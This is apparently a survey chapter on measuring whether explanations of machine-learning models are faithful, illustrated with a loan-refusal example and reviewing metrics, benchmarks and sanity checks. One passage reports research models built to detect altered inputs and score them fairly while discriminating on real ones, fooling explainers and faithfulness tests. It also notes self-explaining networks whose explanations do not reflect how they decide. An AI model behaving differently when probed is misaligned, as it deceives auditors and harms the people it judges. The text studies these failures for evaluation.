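The likely reason is the one Yeh and colleagues gave for removing squares. If a map marks scattered pixels, a model can use the pixels in between to recover most of what was removed, and ROAD's averaging already restores some of it. A smooth map marks whole patches, so removing them leaves no nearby pixels to recover from. If a model really depends on a few scattered pixels, an explainer that found exactly those would do worse on this test than one that marked a vague area around them. When two explainers differ in smoothness, it would be sensible to blur both maps by the same amount before comparing their scores.

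### Preparing the model for gaps

Hase and colleagues propose solving the problem when the model is first trained. The developer trains it on both ordinary inputs and copies with randomly chosen features masked. Inputs with missing features then resemble its training data, and we can test the same model that people use.

Training on masked inputs is the cleanest remedy for a lender about to build a new model. It doesn't help an auditor who has to examine an existing model, because retraining it would produce a different one. A lender might also hesitate to change how it trains its model just to make the explanations easier to test. And random masks don't prepare a model for every pattern of missing input. A network trained on forms with one or two random gaps may still react oddly to a text from which an explainer has removed every adjective.

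*F-Fidelity* (2024) adapts the idea to existing models. It fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on inputs with random parts masked. The masks don't depend on any explainer, so the model can't learn to infer the answer from the shape of an explanation, as it can in ROAR. To test an explanation, F-Fidelity removes only a random portion of the marked features, small enough that the input still resembles the fine-tuning inputs. It repeats this with different random portions and averages the results. One round of fine-tuning is enough for all the explainers being compared, whereas ROAR needs a new model for each.

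*F-Fidelity* tests its measure on explainers that were deliberately made worse by degrees, so that the correct order was known in advance. It reports that the measure recovered this order better than existing measures did on images, time series and text. It also shows that, given a faithful explainer, the scores can reveal how many features the true explanation contains. This would help someone choose $k$, which DeYoung and colleagues had to base on human habits. Fine-tuning still changes the model, though presumably less than training a new one does. An evaluator should at least check that the fine-tuned model makes the same decisions as the original on ordinary inputs. Even if it does, it may rely more on features that the original neglected, because some of the features that the original relied on most were often missing during fine-tuning.

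### Using only real inputs

A dishonest lender can also exploit the gap between real and altered inputs, by training a model to detect altered applications and score them fairly while it discriminates on real ones. Researchers have built such models to fool LIME and SHAP, which both rely on altered inputs. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) shows that these models also fool the tests. In ten comparisons between a genuine explanation and spurious ones, PGU failed to pick out the genuine one seven times and PGI three times.

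The paper proposes a measure called AXE, which doesn't alter any inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and tries to predict the model's output from those features alone, by looking at real inputs with similar values. An ideal explanation scores 1 because the predictions are always right, while an uninformative one scores about 0.5. Because AXE never runs the model on altered inputs, behaving differently on them gives a model no advantage.

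AXE is similar to consistency and has the same limitation. At the postcode lender, an explanation based on debt would get the same top score as one based on the postcode. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to submit an application with high debt from a postcode where nobody has high debt, and then decide how far to trust the model's output for it.

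## Choosing a measure when measures disagree

An evaluator who runs several tests on the same explanations has to decide what to do when the results conflict. Shanklin and colleagues show, using a model small enough to check by hand, that a different explanation of the same output can score best on each of three measures: infidelity, rationale sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### Three measures and three winners

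The model reads four yes-or-no features, which we can think of as four marks against a loan applicant. This applicant has all four marks, and her refusal score is 20. A tester removes a mark by switching it from yes to no. The calculation needs these scores:

| Marks present | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 17 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 19 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 7 |
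| 3, 4 | 6 |
| 1, 4 | 5 |

There are three candidate attributions for the 20. Each assigns one number to each mark, and its rationale is the two marks with the highest numbers.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (best: low) | Rationale sufficiency (best: low) | Comprehensiveness (best: high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
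| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

To measure infidelity, the tester removes one mark at random. The score drops by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the mark. Attribution A gives these same numbers, so its infidelity is 0. Attribution B is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity, the mean of the squared errors, is 102/4 = 25.5. Attribution C is wrong by 10, 2, 2 and 2, so its infidelity is 112/4 = 28.

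To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only the rationale. The three rationales score 1, 7 and 6 on their own, drops of 19, 13 and 14. To measure comprehensiveness, the tester removes the rationale. The remaining marks score 6, 5 and 1, drops of 14, 15 and 19.

The measures disagree because the marks interact. Removing mark 1 from the full form lowers the score by 12 points, yet marks 1 and 2 together are worth only 1 point without the others. Adding a mark never lowers the score, so the model isn't otherwise strange.

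This proves the measures can reverse each other's rankings, but it doesn't show how often. Some reversals are also narrow. B beats C by one point on rationale sufficiency, while C beats B by four on comprehensiveness, so someone who cared equally about both would probably choose C.

### A common form for the measures

Anyone who designs a measure of this kind has to decide which inputs to compare with $x$, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments. Shanklin and colleagues write the faithfulness of an explanation $\pi$ as

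$$F(\pi) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

The distribution $\nu$ generates comparisons $\omega$, each of which specifies an input $x'$. The rule $\ell$ assesses the scores at $x$ and $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments, usually by taking their mean. Higher values of $F$ are better, so measures that prefer low values get a minus sign. The measures used to test attributions and rationales then differ as follows:

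| Measure | Comparison input | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | $x$ after a random change | minus the squared error of the predicted drop | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | $x$ with $n$ random features replaced | the actual drop, paired with the sum of the attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | $x$ without the rationale | drop in score | one comparison only |
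| Deletion | $x$ without its top pixels, at each step | minus the remaining score | mean |
| PGI | $x$ with noise on the top features | absolute change in score | mean |
| Rationale sufficiency | only the rationale | minus the drop in score | one comparison only |
| Insertion | blurred $x$ with its top pixels restored, at each step | score | mean |
| PGU | $x$ with noise on the other features | minus the absolute change in score | mean |

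Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test the numbers in an attribution. Comprehensiveness, deletion and PGI test whether the prediction depends on the selected features, while sufficiency, insertion and PGU test whether those features are enough to support the prediction.

Shanklin and colleagues add conditions to keep the parts separate. The tester may not consult the model's scores when choosing the comparisons, and the assessment may use no information about the model except its scores at $x$ and $x'$. Under these conditions, the form reproduces each measure's ranking of explanations exactly. It doesn't cover ROAR, which trains new models instead of changing the input to a fixed model.

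Changing the comparisons can reverse a ranking even when the formula stays the same. Suppose the tester in the four-mark example removes two marks at a time, choosing at random from the pairs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 1 and 4. The score drops by 14, 15, 19 or 13. Infidelity is then 89.25 for A, 113.25 for B and 107.25 for C, so C now ranks above B.

### Where consistency and sufficiency fit

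Shanklin and colleagues don't put the two measures from Dasgupta and colleagues into their own form, so the extension below is not one of their results.

Sufficiency fits well. An input scores 1 if it gets the same decision as $x$, and 0 otherwise. Local sufficiency is the mean score of comparison inputs drawn from the applicants under $\mu$ to whom the explanation applies. Dasgupta and colleagues don't allow the predicted label to determine whether an explanation applies, so the tester can choose the comparisons without consulting the model.

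Sufficiency therefore belongs with rationale sufficiency, although it takes the values of the unmarked fields from real applicants and measures only whether the decision stays the same. If the comparisons cover every possible input and we take the minimum instead of the mean, we get the strict guarantee that Darwiche and Hirth require of a sufficient reason.

Consistency fits the common form less easily, because the common form scores one explanation at a time and consistency also depends on the explanations given to other applicants. Its comparison inputs are the applicants who received the same explanation, and finding them requires running the explainer on other applications. Two lenders might send our applicant identical "high debt" letters whose consistency differs because the lenders sent different letters to everybody else.

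Most explainers also query the model, so under consistency the model's outputs help determine the comparison group. The letter "the model refused your application" is the extreme case, because the decision itself selects the group, which guarantees perfect consistency. We could extend the form to score whole explainers only by dropping the ban on consulting the model, and without that ban, explanations like this letter would be allowed.

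### Three readings of disagreement

What an evaluator should do about conflicting results depends on why they conflict. Shanklin and colleagues consider three possibilities.

- Rival concepts: people may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do of fairness. One person might require the model's internal computation to run through the stated features, while another is satisfied if removing those features lowers the score.
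- Different specifications: people may agree that an explanation must be accurate about the model, but fill in differently what it claims and over which inputs.
- Noisy indicators: the measures may all be estimates of one quantity, like thermometers that give different readings of the same room.

They argue for different specifications. All eight measures in their table evaluate an explanation using the model's scores at $x$ and at other inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy. But they define different quantities, so computing comprehensiveness and rationale sufficiency perfectly would not resolve the conflict over the four marks. A rationale or an attribution also doesn't specify what it claims, so we should expect people to fill in the claim in several ways.

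Shanklin and colleagues' argument against rival concepts is weakened by their conditions, which admit only measures that use the model's scores. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the computation inside the model would reject every row of the table. The lookup table that always agrees with the loan formula would get the same result as the formula on every test, though it computes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the three possibilities can occur together, and they limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

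Noise also explains part of the disagreement. A tester who samples a few hundred subsets gets an estimate with sampling error, and a network may produce odd outputs when a form has missing entries. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the value that replaces a missing feature is part of the claim or a source of error. The answer seems to depend on why the tester chose that value. A lender who substitutes the income of applicants who narrowly passed is making a claim about those applicants. A tester who fills part of a photograph with gray is usually trying to approximate missing information, and the approximation may be poor.

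*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) treats measures as indicators of varying quality and rates each by the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. This makes sense when one explanation, such as a random one, is plainly worse under any specification, but it can't settle the choice among A, B and C.

Averaging faithfulness measures should reduce the error if they are noisy estimates of one quantity. If they test different claims, the average is hard to interpret, because an explanation that is excellent for one purpose and useless for another would get a middling score.

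### How often measures and explainers disagree

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three measures on five tabular datasets, including one of German credit applicants. They explained a small neural network and a logistic regression for each dataset. Their explainers were two versions of SHAP, plus integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to $x$. They ran each explainer with four kinds of reference: the median of every feature, a sample of the training data, the five nearest inputs, and five inputs from the opposite class.

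Barr and colleagues report little consensus among the measures, but two of them, PGI and ablation, gave the same top three explanations, in the same order, on all five datasets, although their full rankings differed. Ablation disturbs features in order of importance and tracks how much the model's performance falls. Only the third measure gave a different top three. It scores an explainer by how closely its explanations resemble those of the other explainers, and Barr and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably select a bad one. Disagreement with this measure is therefore little reason to distrust the other two.

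The choice of reference also mattered a great deal. Explanations that used an opposite-class reference made up 11 of the 15 entries in the lists that PGI and ablation agreed on.

Barr and colleagues also tested the measures on explanations of known quality. They took correct attributions for a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs. Ablation scores got steadily worse, as they should, but PGI scores did not. The likely reason is that they added similar noise to every numerical feature, and in a nearly linear model the effect of such noise depends mainly on the feature's weight, which is the same for every input. PGI scores would then barely change when an input received another input's explanation. This is a difference in specification, though a user who expected PGI to detect swapped explanations would call it a defect.

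Rankings under PGI alone can change with $k$, the number of top features that receive noise. On a dataset of spam emails with 57 features, the best reference for integrated gradients was the opposite class for $k$ up to 11, a training sample for $k$ from 12 to 41, and the median for larger $k$. There is no theory for choosing $k$.

Explainers disagree too, which is why people turn to measures. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Almost all of them routinely used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought that numbers from different explainers weren't comparable. The data scientists counted two explanations as disagreeing if the top features, their order or their signs differed, and one had seen bankruptcy count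 toward a refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on tables, text and images. On news articles, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words usually had the same rank in two explanations. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP when both scored large patches, but 0.001 between two gradient-based explainers that scored single pixels. Disagreement generally increased with the number of features. When the researchers asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favorite explainer, or reported no method.

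Both sets of experiments used small or older models, such as logistic regressions and a standard image classifier, but later work has found the same problem with other kinds of model. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, studied graph neural networks, whose inputs are objects joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. They found that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail tests to explanations that language models wrote in ordinary sentences. On one set of questions, 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model, passed one test and failed the other, compared with the 50% expected if each result were an independent coin toss.

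Even when measures agree, an explanation may be unfaithful. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that some graph networks designed to explain themselves can predict as well as possible while giving explanations unrelated to how they make their predictions. Most faithfulness measures can fail to detect this.

### No explainer is best for every comparison

Much of the disagreement among explainers has the same source as the disagreement among measures. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common explainers all approximate the model near $x$ by a simpler function. Each finds

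$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\big[L(s, g, x, \xi)\big],$$

where $g$ is a linear function, $\xi$ is a random change to the input and $L$ measures how badly $g$ matches the model after that change. The explainers differ in the loss $L$ and in the neighborhood $\mathcal{Z}$, the distribution of changes. A gradient uses tiny changes. LIME and SHAP switch whole features off, while integrated gradients scales the entire input between zero and its actual value.

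If the model is not linear, the most faithful explanation can differ between these neighborhoods. Suppose a lender's refusal score falls by two points for every extra £1,000 of income up to £36,000, and then stops falling. For an applicant on £30,000, the gradient is −2 per £1,000. Replacing her income with the average of £42,000 lowers the score by 12, or one point per £1,000. An explanation with a slope of −2 predicts a drop of 24 for that replacement, twice the actual drop. A slope of −1 predicts the replacement correctly but gives only half the true effect of a £1,000 raise.

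Han and colleagues state the general result as a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any function in the chosen simple class can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighborhood, there is another in which its error is at least $d$. This is because every explanation has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and we can choose a neighborhood that contains that input. That neighborhood may not matter in practice. An explanation of the prediction for an applicant who earns £30,000 may be good even if it fails for people who earn £3 million.

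Their experiments used more realistic neighborhoods. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from facts about a country, explained 100 predictions, and changed the features that each explainer ranked lowest. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise, the best explainers were the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. So each explainer did well on the kind of change it was built to predict. Results on a dataset of home-equity borrowers were similar.

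One proposed minimal test for choosing an explainer is whether it recovers the weights of a linear model. For numerical data, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass, while standard LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. With zero as the reference, they would give our applicant's income −60, which is the weight of −2 times 30. But this test favors rates over contributions. The loan model's gradient passes even though it is the same for every applicant. A developer checking the formula would want those weights, but a refused applicant needs to know what set her apart from people who succeeded.

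### Reasons for refusing credit

US law on credit refusal notices limits the choice of measure but doesn't determine it. Shanklin and colleagues trace the duty to give reasons to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The official interpretation forbids lenders from omitting any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. It doesn't require them to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or prescribe one method for selecting the reasons.

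The federal regulator confirmed in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, and in 2026 it removed a different part of the regulation, on practices that are discriminatory in effect. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty survived both changes. The notices are meant to discourage lenders from discriminating by making them state their reasons, and to help applicants improve their record or correct errors in it.

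Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, for which the bank later filed a patent application. Shanklin and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Group related features into factors that a letter can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model approves.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference profile's score among the factors.
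4. Name the factors with the largest Shapley values.

The procedure implicitly maximizes a measure of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the selected letter scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. This variant replaces random groups of factors with their reference values, using a particular weighting, and correlates the drop in score with the share of the letter's factors in the group. If the bank tested its letters with this measure, they would always get the highest score. The test would show that the software had followed the procedure, but not that the procedure had picked the right reasons.

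The choice of reference profile can change which reason ranks first. Suppose the average applicant who just passes earns £36,000, owes £5,000 and has three years in the job, which gives a score of 50. Compared with that profile, our applicant's debt contributes 20 points and her income 12. Compared with the stronger applicant who earns £50,000 and owes £10,000, her income contributes 40 points and her debt 15. If the letter gives only one reason, switching from the first profile to the second would change that reason from debt to income.

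The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a reference profile at the favorable 75th percentile of every feature, though the method allows others. A reference close to the passing mark, which Shanklin and colleagues prefer, suits a refusal letter better, but many profiles lie close to the mark. For example, an applicant with £45,000 of income, £25,000 of debt and five years in the job also scores 50. Compared with her, our applicant's debt contributes nothing. Averaging over real applicants near the mark gives the lender less freedom to pick a convenient profile.

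Joint effects are harder to settle. In the two-reason letter discussed earlier, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points, missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The total is 9.5, and the Shapley procedure names missed payments and inquiries. We can score that letter and two alternatives in four ways:

| The letter names | Total Shapley value (best: high) | Rationale sufficiency (best: low) | Comprehensiveness (best: high) | Average drop from correcting one named factor (best: high) |
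|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| Short history, heavy use | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Missed payments, heavy use | 5 | 6.5 | 7 | 3.5 |

Each letter is best by at least one measure. The Shapley letter is best if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility. It also divides the joint effect between factors, which avoids counting the same 4 points twice. The letter about history and heavy use is best for an applicant who wants to find a single error in her file. The third letter is best for an applicant who intends to correct everything on the list, because doing so removes 7 of the 9.5 points.

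There is a good case for using comprehensiveness here, since the notices are supposed to help applicants improve. It also works when a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse, because it tests correcting both together. But the letter it selects names heavy use and omits the short history, although the two factors had identical roles, and the rule forbids omitting a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender may use Shapley values if it can justify ranking reasons by shares of responsibility, and that the mathematical properties of those values don't provide that justification.

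### What to write down before measuring

An evaluator who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that favors the preferred explainer. It is safer to write down the following choices first:

- The claim, in a sentence that the recipient would recognize. For example, "correcting the factors in this letter would lower your refusal score more than correcting any other two."
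- The explanation under test, in the form that people will receive. If the letter names two factors, the test should score those two factors and not the full attribution.
- The comparisons: real or altered inputs, the reference profile, which features change together, and the size of any noise.
- The response that counts in the explanation's favor. This could be an unchanged decision, a drop in the score, or a change in either direction.
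- The way of combining results within one application and across applicants. A mean allows rare failures and a minimum does not, and a lender may also want separate figures for each group of applicants.
- The assumptions inside the explainer. Sarpong and Commey list five: what a missing feature means, what the reference is, which path leads from the reference to the input, which altered inputs count as nearby, and how credit passes through a network. Where these match the comparisons in the test, the explainer has an advantage over its rivals that the evaluator should disclose.

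## Checking a measure on models whose reasoning is known

An evaluator can settle all those choices in advance and still not know whether the measure works. If an explainer gets a poor comprehensiveness score on a large network, it may have picked the wrong features, or the measure may give the right ones a poor score. To tell which happened, we need a model whose correct explanation we already know. The loan formula is one such model, and researchers have built larger ones.

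### A model that anyone can read

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on artificial pictures of circles, squares and crosses, with each of the 16,384 pixels as a feature. The path from root to leaf shows which pixels the tree checked for a given picture. They took those pixels as the explanation and weighted each by its impurity score, which reflects how well the tree's split on that pixel separates the training pictures. They regard this explanation as perfectly faithful, so a correct measure should give it a perfect score.

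Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four measures on models whose reasoning is known: infidelity, faithfulness correlation and two others that alter regions of the picture. None gave the expected value, and the best was 30% away from it. The researchers conclude that current measures are too unreliable for real use.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The path correctly identifies the pixels the tree checked, but the weights don't predict how much the output changes when a pixel changes, which is what infidelity tests. Consider a tree that refuses applicants with an income below £36,000 and a debt above £10,000. Our applicant meets both conditions. If we replace her debt of £25,000 with the average of £12,000, it is still above the threshold and the tree still refuses her. Debt therefore gets a comprehensiveness of zero, which is the correct value for that measure, even though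 the tree checked it. Some of the 30% may come from this kind of mismatch. A fairer test would compare each measure with the correct answer for the quantity it is meant to measure, which we can work out for the loan formula.

A tree may also be a poor substitute for a network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that their trees rely on pixels scattered across the whole picture, while image networks detect local patterns, so a measure could work well on one and badly on the other. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests explainers in a fully synthetic setting, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive compared with real networks, but defends them as a way to find faults before deployment. That is reasonable when an explainer fails, since one that can't handle a simple model needs fixing, but success on a simple model is weaker evidence that the explainer will work on a real network.

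### Planting a feature in the data

Another approach is to train an ordinary model on data altered so that one feature should drive some of its predictions. Sippy, Bansal and Weld (*Data Staining*, 2020) did this with reviews of films, phones and books. They chose two words at random and gave every training review containing both words the label that had been rarer among those reviews. They kept a trained model only if it followed this rule on at least 90% of the unseen reviews containing both words. They then used each explainer to pick out the most important words in reviews whose label the rule had changed, and counted how many of the two chosen words were among them.

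A simple greedy explainer, which removes words to find those with the largest effect on the output, did best on most of the black-box models. It usually beat LIME and SHAP, though it did worse than both on decision trees. Sippy and colleagues found its success surprising, because the rule depends on a combination of words, which the greedy explainer ignores. But the rule needs both words, so it no longer applies when either one is removed, as with the lender who refuses only people with high debt and low income. If either word had been enough, the greedy explainer might well have missed both.

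The 90% check shows that the model makes the planned decisions, but not that it makes them for the planned reason. If "cotton" only ever appears next to "candy", a model trained on a rule about "cotton" may use "candy" instead, and an explainer that correctly reports "candy" loses points. Sippy and colleagues answer that this affects all explainers alike, so averaging over many random rules still gives a fair comparison. But averaging can fail to distinguish a faithful explainer from one that ignores the model. Suppose every planted word has a perfect substitute and the model uses the substitute half the time. A perfectly faithful explainer then names the planted word half the time, and so does one that picks between the two words at random. The problem was probably small in these experiments, where the highest correlation between any two words was 0.62.

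Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, remove the alternatives instead. They start with photographs of two similar bird species and proceed as follows:

1. Flip each photograph's label with probability one half, so that the bird no longer gives any information about the label.
2. Alter part of every photograph that now has a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region.
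3. Train a network and keep it only if its test accuracy is above 95%.

A network that ignores the alteration can only guess. With 200 test photographs, the chance of guessing 95% of them correctly is less than one in $10^{40}$, so any network that passes must be using the alteration.

Earlier designs lacked this guarantee. In one, every dog appeared against one kind of background and every bird against another, and the designers assumed the network used the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it could do well from the animal alone, the background alone or both. They make a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which compares models that supposedly differ in how much one feature matters. A network may also use the absence of a feature. If positive pictures have a watermark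 at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, an empty top edge is a good reason for a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attributions to either edge as correct.

Of the 100 networks, 70 passed the accuracy test. Nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% there, but the altered areas covered 40% of the picture on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. SHAP also found conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, which people most need an explainer to find.

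In a second experiment, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. The network's accuracy was over 97%, so it must have used the articles. Yet articles received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that select a rationale before classifying did nearly perfectly on this test, but when only half of each review had informative articles, they sometimes also selected articles from the other half.

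Both studies evaluate explainers but do not test the measures. An evaluator could use the same models to test a measure by checking whether it gives higher scores to the explainers that find the planted feature.

### Scrambling the model

We can sometimes test an explainer without knowing the right explanation, by changing the model in a way that should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. In a second check, they trained a copy of the network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorized them, and compared its explanations with the original network's. An explainer whose maps stay the same can't be describing what the network learned.

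The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. After several layers were randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the sizes of the attributions still correlated with the originals. But the signs were scrambled, so the signed correlation fell to about zero.

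A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the outcome also depends on the pictures. It used pictures containing several objects and trained separate models to recognize different objects. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed too, highlighting the object that determined the label. Failing the original check therefore doesn't prove that an explainer ignores the model on every task. Passing is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because an explainer that used the network's weights to generate random numbers would pass easily.

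Scrambling a network's weights is harder to use as a test of measures. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), infidelity rose sharply once two or three layers were random, while max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, barely moved. The rise does not show that infidelity detects unfaithful explanations, because the gradient of a scrambled network can describe that network as faithfully as the original gradient described the original network. The paper suggests that random weights make the network's output less smooth, which would increase infidelity even if the explainer were not at fault.

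### Reliability without a known answer

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, turned to psychology, where researchers routinely test questionnaires without knowing anybody's true score. A measure can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, and still measure the wrong thing. An unreliable measure, however, can't be measuring the right thing well. They asked three questions:

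- Does the measure rank the explainers in the same order on every picture?
- Do different explainers' scores rise and fall together from picture to picture?
- Do different measures of faithfulness agree about the same maps?

One experiment used a small image network, 10,000 photographs, four explainers and an edge detector. One measure changed single pixels and correlated the attributions with the resulting changes in the score. The other was a form of deletion that started with either the most or the least important pixels.

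For the first question, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same on every picture and about 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. For the second question, the average correlation between explainers ranged from 0.13 to 0.67. For the third, the correlations between measures ranged from −0.22 to 0.77.

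Some of this inconsistency may be real, because an explainer can be more faithful on one picture than on another, as Jacovi and Goldberg expect, and measures that test different claims should sometimes disagree. The edge detector gives clearer evidence of a flawed measure, because we know it ignores the network and so shouldn't get the best score. It ranked low when the test removed the most important pixels first, but it got the best score when the least important went first. Edge detectors assign low importance to areas of flat color, and replacing those areas with an average color removes little that the network needs. This is a good reason to distrust the test that removes the least important pixels first, at least when it replaces them with an average color.

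*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts the first two questions to newer measures, and likewise treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned the idea into a single score. Their software, MetaQuantus, changes the picture or the network's weights, either too little to alter the prediction or enough to alter it. A measure's scores and its ranking of explainers should stay the same after a small change, and its scores should shift and get worse after a large one. The final score, between 0 and 1, is the average of these four components.

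Two of the ten measures tested concern faithfulness. On ImageNet photographs, pixel-flipping, a close relative of deletion, scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. No measure scored close to 1, partly because of how the score is computed. One component is the average p-value of a test for whether a measure's scores shifted after a small change. When there is no real shift, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. Both faithfulness measures got about 0.5 on this component.

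The component for ranking explainers is more informative. The experiment had three explainers, so if a small change made the ranking random, each explainer would keep its place a third of the time. The rate was 0.33 or 0.34 for faithfulness correlation, depending on whether the picture or the weights changed, and above 0.7 for pixel-flipping. On these photographs, a change too small to affect the prediction was enough to reshuffle the ranking by faithfulness correlation.

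A high score from MetaQuantus doesn't mean that a measure tracks faithfulness. Suppose a measure ignores the explanation and returns the network's confidence in its original prediction. Small changes would leave the ranking of explainers unchanged, and large ones would nearly always shift and lower the measure's scores. The measure would get close to full marks on three of MetaQuantus's four components, giving it an overall score of at least about 0.75, which is higher than pixel-flipping's. A correct measure could also lose points, because an explainer may still be faithful to a badly damaged network.

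### Changing what a language model believes

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests measures on explanations written in ordinary sentences. It edits facts in a language model so that the reason for the model's answer is known. For example, one copy of the model is edited to treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A measure passes on a pair of explanations if, for a given copy, it scores the matching one strictly higher. Its diagnosticity is the share of pairs on which it passes.

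The tests covered seven measures. The counterfactual edits measure inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares the input words to which SHAP attributes the answer with those to which it attributes the explanation. Each of the other four alters the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and records how the answer's score changes. The four alterations are cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it and replacing it with dots.

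The main experiments used two models from 2024, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Two of the four tasks gave these diagnosticities:

| Measure | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Analogies, Qwen | Analogies, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.345 | 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 |
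| Rewording | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| Replacing with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Cutting short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Rewording came closest to passing, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model, although the difference from 0.5 was statistically significant in only five. Replacing the reasoning with dots did well for Qwen on facts, but for Gemma it usually failed to score the faithful explanation higher. In a further test of four of the measures on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, diagnosticity showed no clear trend with model size.

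Simulatability and counterfactual edits score near zero because they return only a few possible values, so the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. A measure that tossed a separate coin to pass or fail each explanation would have a diagnosticity of 0.25, not 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots measure to a pass or a fail, its diagnosticity for Qwen on facts fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Failing to separate the pairs is a serious defect, but it doesn't mean that these measures prefer unfaithful explanations.

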